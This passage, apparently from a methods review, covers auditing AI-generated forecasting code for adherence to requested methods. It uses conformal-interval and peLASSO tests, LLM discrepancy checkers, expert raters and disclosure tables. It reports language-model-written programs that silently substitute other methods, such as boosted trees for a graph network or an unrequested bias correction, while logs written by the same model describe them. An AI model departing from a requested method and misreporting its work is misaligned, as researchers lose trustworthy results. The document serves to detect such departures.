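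Suppose the program has stored 100 past errors of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 admissions. An 80% interval then extends 80 admissions on either side of the forecast. The table compares two ways it could widen. In the adaptive column, the stored errors stay fixed and only the rate changes. In the other column, the rate stays at 0.2 and each miss (an error of 150) replaces a stored error below 80.

| Misses so far | Working rate | Half-width, adaptive rate | Half-width, fixed rate and recent errors |
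|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 84 | 81 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 88 | 82 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 92 | 83 |

Both intervals widen, so widening alone doesn't show that the program uses the adaptive method. With a shorter window, the fixed-rate version can widen more than the adaptive one. If it stores only ten errors, from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, three such misses raise the half-width from 80 to 150. Recalibrating on a window of recent errors is also a recognized technique. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes the EnbPI algorithm, which adapts this way, and ERA's version of UM-DeepOutbreak, which also uses recent errors, would probably adapt the same way.

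A better test holds the stored errors fixed and changes only the record of hits and misses. The record should include hits, because a program that lowers the rate by 0.04 after each miss but never raises it would pass the three-miss test. Under the real rule, each hit adds 0.01, so twelve hits should bring the rate back from 0.08 to 0.20.

If the reviewer can't get inside the program, a long simulated series can help. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, prove that after $T$ outcomes the share of misses differs from the target $\alpha$ by at most

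$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the starting rate and $\gamma$ the step size. For the values here, the bound is $17/T$. It guarantees a miss rate within five percentage points of the target after 340 outcomes, but after 30 weekly outcomes it allows a gap of 57 points. One season in one state is therefore far too short for this test.

On a simulated series where every error is larger than all the earlier ones, the fixed-rate version misses every time, while the adaptive rule's miss rate still approaches 20% because it occasionally produces infinitely wide intervals. A program that has to return finite numbers can't do that, so a fair test would let the errors rise for a while and then level off.

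The test can also raise false alarms. Gibbs and Candès describe a variant that responds to a weighted average of recent misses instead of only the latest one, and they found that it performed almost identically to the original rule. With their weights and a recent miss rate of 20%, three misses would lower the working rate only to 0.198, 0.194 and 0.188. A reviewer who insisted on 0.16, 0.12 and 0.08 would reject code that follows a published version of the method. The original rule would also fail this check with the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, because it too would end at 0.188.

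### An average that leaves its range

The second test applies to the variant of peLASSO that selects forecasters with LASSO and averages their forecasts. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers it averages. If the selected forecasters predict growth of 1.2%, 1.5% and 1.8%, the program must return 1.5%, and anything below 1.2% or above 1.8% is wrong.

Run 2's bias correction can break this rule. It subtracts 0.8 times the previous error, so if the last forecast was 0.5 points too high, a forecast of 1.5% becomes 1.1%, which is outside the range. But if the last forecast was only 0.3 points too high, the result is 1.26%, which is inside the range, so the program passes.

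The reviewer can make the test more sensitive by setting every forecaster's current prediction to 1.5%. The range then shrinks to a single point, so any correction becomes visible. This version would also catch the addition in Run 3, where 30% of the forecast comes from a method that adds a learned adjustment to each forecaster's equal weight. If the adjustments add up to 0.2, that method returns 1.8% and the blend returns 1.59%.

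A program can pass without using peLASSO. The simple average passes, and so do Run 1, which returns a weighted quantile, and the version of Run 2 without the bias correction, which returns a median. To distinguish these from peLASSO, the reviewer can raise one forecaster's current prediction by 0.3 points. LASSO selects forecasters from past data, so the selection should not change. The peLASSO forecast should rise by 0.1 if that forecaster is one of three selected, and otherwise stay the same. A simple average of all 23 forecasters would rise by 0.013 whichever prediction was raised, and a median of three would not change if the raised prediction was already the highest.

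Even this doesn't prove that LASSO made the selection, because a program that averages the three forecasters with the best recent records responds in the same way. The reviewer therefore has to run a standard LASSO routine on the same history and check whether it selects the same forecasters for some value of λ. Any value is acceptable, because Shin left that choice to the search. Shin's grid has 200 values, so LASSO can produce at most 200 of the 1,771 possible selections of three forecasters from 23, and a different method is unlikely to match quarter after quarter by luck.

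The range test applies only to the averaging variant. The full two-step method can give forecasters negative weights or weights that don't add up to one, so its forecasts may legitimately fall outside the range.

### Language models as checkers

Most researchers do not have time to read thousands of programs, so language models are attractive as checkers. The best evidence on the models' reliability comes from comparisons of research papers with their published code. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real discrepancies from code repositories and reproducibility reports, and added 543 artificial ones by having GPT-5 change code. They gave each paper and its code to 22 models and asked them to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones.

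The models were better at avoiding false alarms. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the reports from three models by hand and pooled all the meaningful discrepancies they knew of, 129 in total:

| Model | Share of known discrepancies found | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 55.8% | 69.9% |

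Discrepancies that neither the models nor earlier reports had noticed are missing from the pool, so the true detection rates may be lower.

Detection also depended on the kind of discrepancy. Models were best at detecting steps from the paper that the code lacked, worse at detecting steps it implemented differently, and worst at detecting steps in the code that the paper didn't mention. This is probably because a checker can look for each described step in the code, but code contains many details that a description doesn't need to mention. A missing graph network should therefore be easier to catch than an added bias correction.

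*Dude* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) reduced this weakness by having some agents start from the paper and others from the code. On the 92 real discrepancies, GPT-5.4 working alone found 58.7%, and 91.5% of its counted reports were correct. Dividing the work among several agents raised detection to 75.0% but lowered the share of correct reports to 74.2%. Some agents treated one way of implementing a vague sentence as the only correct way, and others reported trivial code. Dude has the agents settle what the paper specifies, and it filters out unimportant code. It found 80.4% of the discrepancies, with 93.7% of counted reports correct, and used only 7% more tokens than the single model. On 20 other recent papers, it reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, while the simpler team of agents reported 46 valid and 21 invalid.

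A checker that detects 80% of the 92 discrepancies still misses 18. If 12 of 50 programs in a search study departed from their requests and the checker never raised a false alarm, about 6% of the programs it cleared would still be departures at 80% detection, and about 14% at 47% detection.

Checkers may do better on forecasting programs than on SciCoQA, where accuracy fell as the input grew. The median SciCoQA codebase has about 39,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of ERA's average response in the COVID-19 task. But forecasting programs may be harder to check if they come from a search, which can favor the departures a checker misses, and most published code hasn't been through such a search.

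Agreement between two language models is not enough to validate either. Baumgärtner and Gurevych used GPT-OSS 20B to decide whether a reported discrepancy matched a known one. They compared its decisions with their own on 1,039 reports, and it reached an F1 score of 87.5%. (F1 combines the share of true matches found with the share of claimed matches that are correct.) A second model, Qwen3 32B, agreed closely with GPT-OSS 20B but scored only 70.0% against the human decisions.

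### Expert raters

Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to save them for the programs that support a study's main conclusions and for a random sample of the rest. They should work independently, without seeing the scores, the developers' verdicts or code comments that claim success. A rater who knows that a program scored well may be more forgiving about a substitution.

The raters also need written definitions. PaperBench, a benchmark in which language models reproduce whole papers, has a hand-written rubric for each paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych describe these rubrics as high-quality but expensive. A list of required and forbidden components is a less expensive version of the same idea, and it lets raters disagree about one component without agreeing on a label like "Partially Follow."

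Raw agreement between raters can be misleading when most programs get the same verdict. If two raters each answer "follows" for a random 90% of programs, they agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the raters actually agree on 90% of programs, kappa is only 0.44.

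Researchers can estimate how much the raters miss by planting departures from the method in some of the programs, as Baumgärtner and Gurevych did to make their artificial discrepancies. Planted departures may be easier to find than real ones, so a high detection rate on them may overestimate how many real departures the raters catch. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the artificial discrepancies, well above the best result on the real ones, though having created them may have given it an advantage.

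### Fixing the structure first

Evaluators can check code more easily when the model's structure is written down before the code. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiAgent, which first turns a written scenario into a flow graph. The nodes are groups of people, such as susceptible or infectious, and the arrows are the moves allowed between them. Fixed rules reject invalid graphs. Language model agents then compare the graph with the scenario and require an epidemiological reason for every arrow. After these checks, another agent writes the simulator within a fixed code skeleton and without access to the training settings.

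More checks follow once the code exists. EpiAgent compares the code with the graph and tests that no group has a negative size and that the total population stays constant, apart from deaths. In the SEIR model, the second condition holds because every outflow is an inflow somewhere else:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\frac{SI}{N},\quad \frac{dE}{dt}=\beta\frac{SI}{N}-\sigma E,\quad \frac{dI}{dt}=\sigma E-\gamma I,\quad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I$$

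The four right-hand sides of the SEIR equations add up to zero, but they would also do so if a program replaced $\beta SI/N$ with $cS$, a fixed share of the susceptible people. That program contains no contagion, because people fall ill at the same rate even when nobody is infectious. The comparison with the graph might reveal the substitution, though the arrow from susceptible to exposed is still there. A reviewer can detect it by starting the simulation with nobody exposed or infectious, since the substitute still produces infections and the SEIR model does not.

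Datta and colleagues also include hybrid models in which a neural network learns the parameters, and they acknowledge that these are harder to interpret. If the network can change the transmission rate every week, it can fit a wide range of epidemic curves, so the graph restricts the forecasts much less than it appears to.

Searches for trading signals have a similar problem. They look for formulas that predict which stocks will do better than others, usually starting from a hypothesis about the market, and score the formulas on past prices. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *QuantaAlpha* that this noisy feedback can gradually pull a formula away from its hypothesis. Their system writes a description of the hypothesis, then a formula made from a fixed library of operators, and finally the code. A language model checks that the hypothesis, description and formula agree, and that the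 code computes the formula. If a check fails, the system rewrites the faulty part until it passes or the retries run out. *AlphaAgent* (2025) had earlier scored how well the hypothesis, description and formula agreed.

The last step, from formula to code, is the easiest to verify, because a reviewer can calculate the formula separately and compare the numbers. Whether a formula expresses a hypothesis is a matter of judgment, and *FaVOR* (2026) uses data to inform that judgment. It breaks the hypothesis into observable market conditions, sorts the data into groups by the formula's value, and has a language model judge whether the pattern across the groups fits each condition. For instance, if a formula is meant to measure unusually heavy trading, trading volume should rise steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Another formula that happens to rise with volume would also pass, so the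 test checks how a formula behaves more than the mechanism behind it.

A system can also change the label when the code changes. *X-Alpha* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks the hypothesis and the explanation against the code and repairs mismatches. When it stores a result in memory, it classifies the signal by the mechanism in the code, which may have changed during the search. Under that rule, the COVID-19 program named STGNN-AgACI would have been recorded as a boosted-tree model. This prevents the graph network from getting credit for the result, but it doesn't help a researcher who wanted to test a graph network.

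### What to disclose

A study should report accuracy and adherence separately, next to each other and wherever it ranks programs. The two best-documented departures could have appeared like this:

| Requested method | What the code does | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network with adaptive conformal intervals | Quantile regression with boosted trees and simple post-processing | Beat the hub ensemble on three test dates | Neither component present |
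| Two-step peLASSO with automatic tuning | Median of recently successful forecasters, minus 0.8 times the last error | RMSE 19% below the simple average on the holdout | No LASSO; unrequested bias correction |

The report should also include the raters' rubric, the number of raters, how often they agreed, and whether they knew the scores. It should include the full request too, because readers can't judge whether code follows a description they haven't seen.

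The search log should cover every program, including discarded ones, and ideally include each program's code. Shin's replication archive contains the logs and the final code but not the complete version history, so recovering every intermediate program requires the original working directory. The logs contain a one-line description of each attempt, but the language model that wrote the code also wrote the descriptions.

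Leaving out failures can make a success rate meaningless. *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (He, 2026) examined a project that had released a catalog of 1,837 trading formulas. None had reversed direction on new data, but the catalog included only formulas with positive results on new data, so the reversal rate could only be zero. The paper then evaluated a separate pool of 1,047 formulas without dropping the failures. Of the 923 that could be scored, 252 (27%) had a negative association with returns. Simple formulas that involved no training also tended to have positive associations, so even the 671 positive results don't show that the language model added anything.

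The same audit found that the project had compared two runs using different averages, one over all the candidates kept and the other over the best candidate from each round. A report on a forecasting search should therefore state which candidates each average includes, and give the score of a simple method on the same data.
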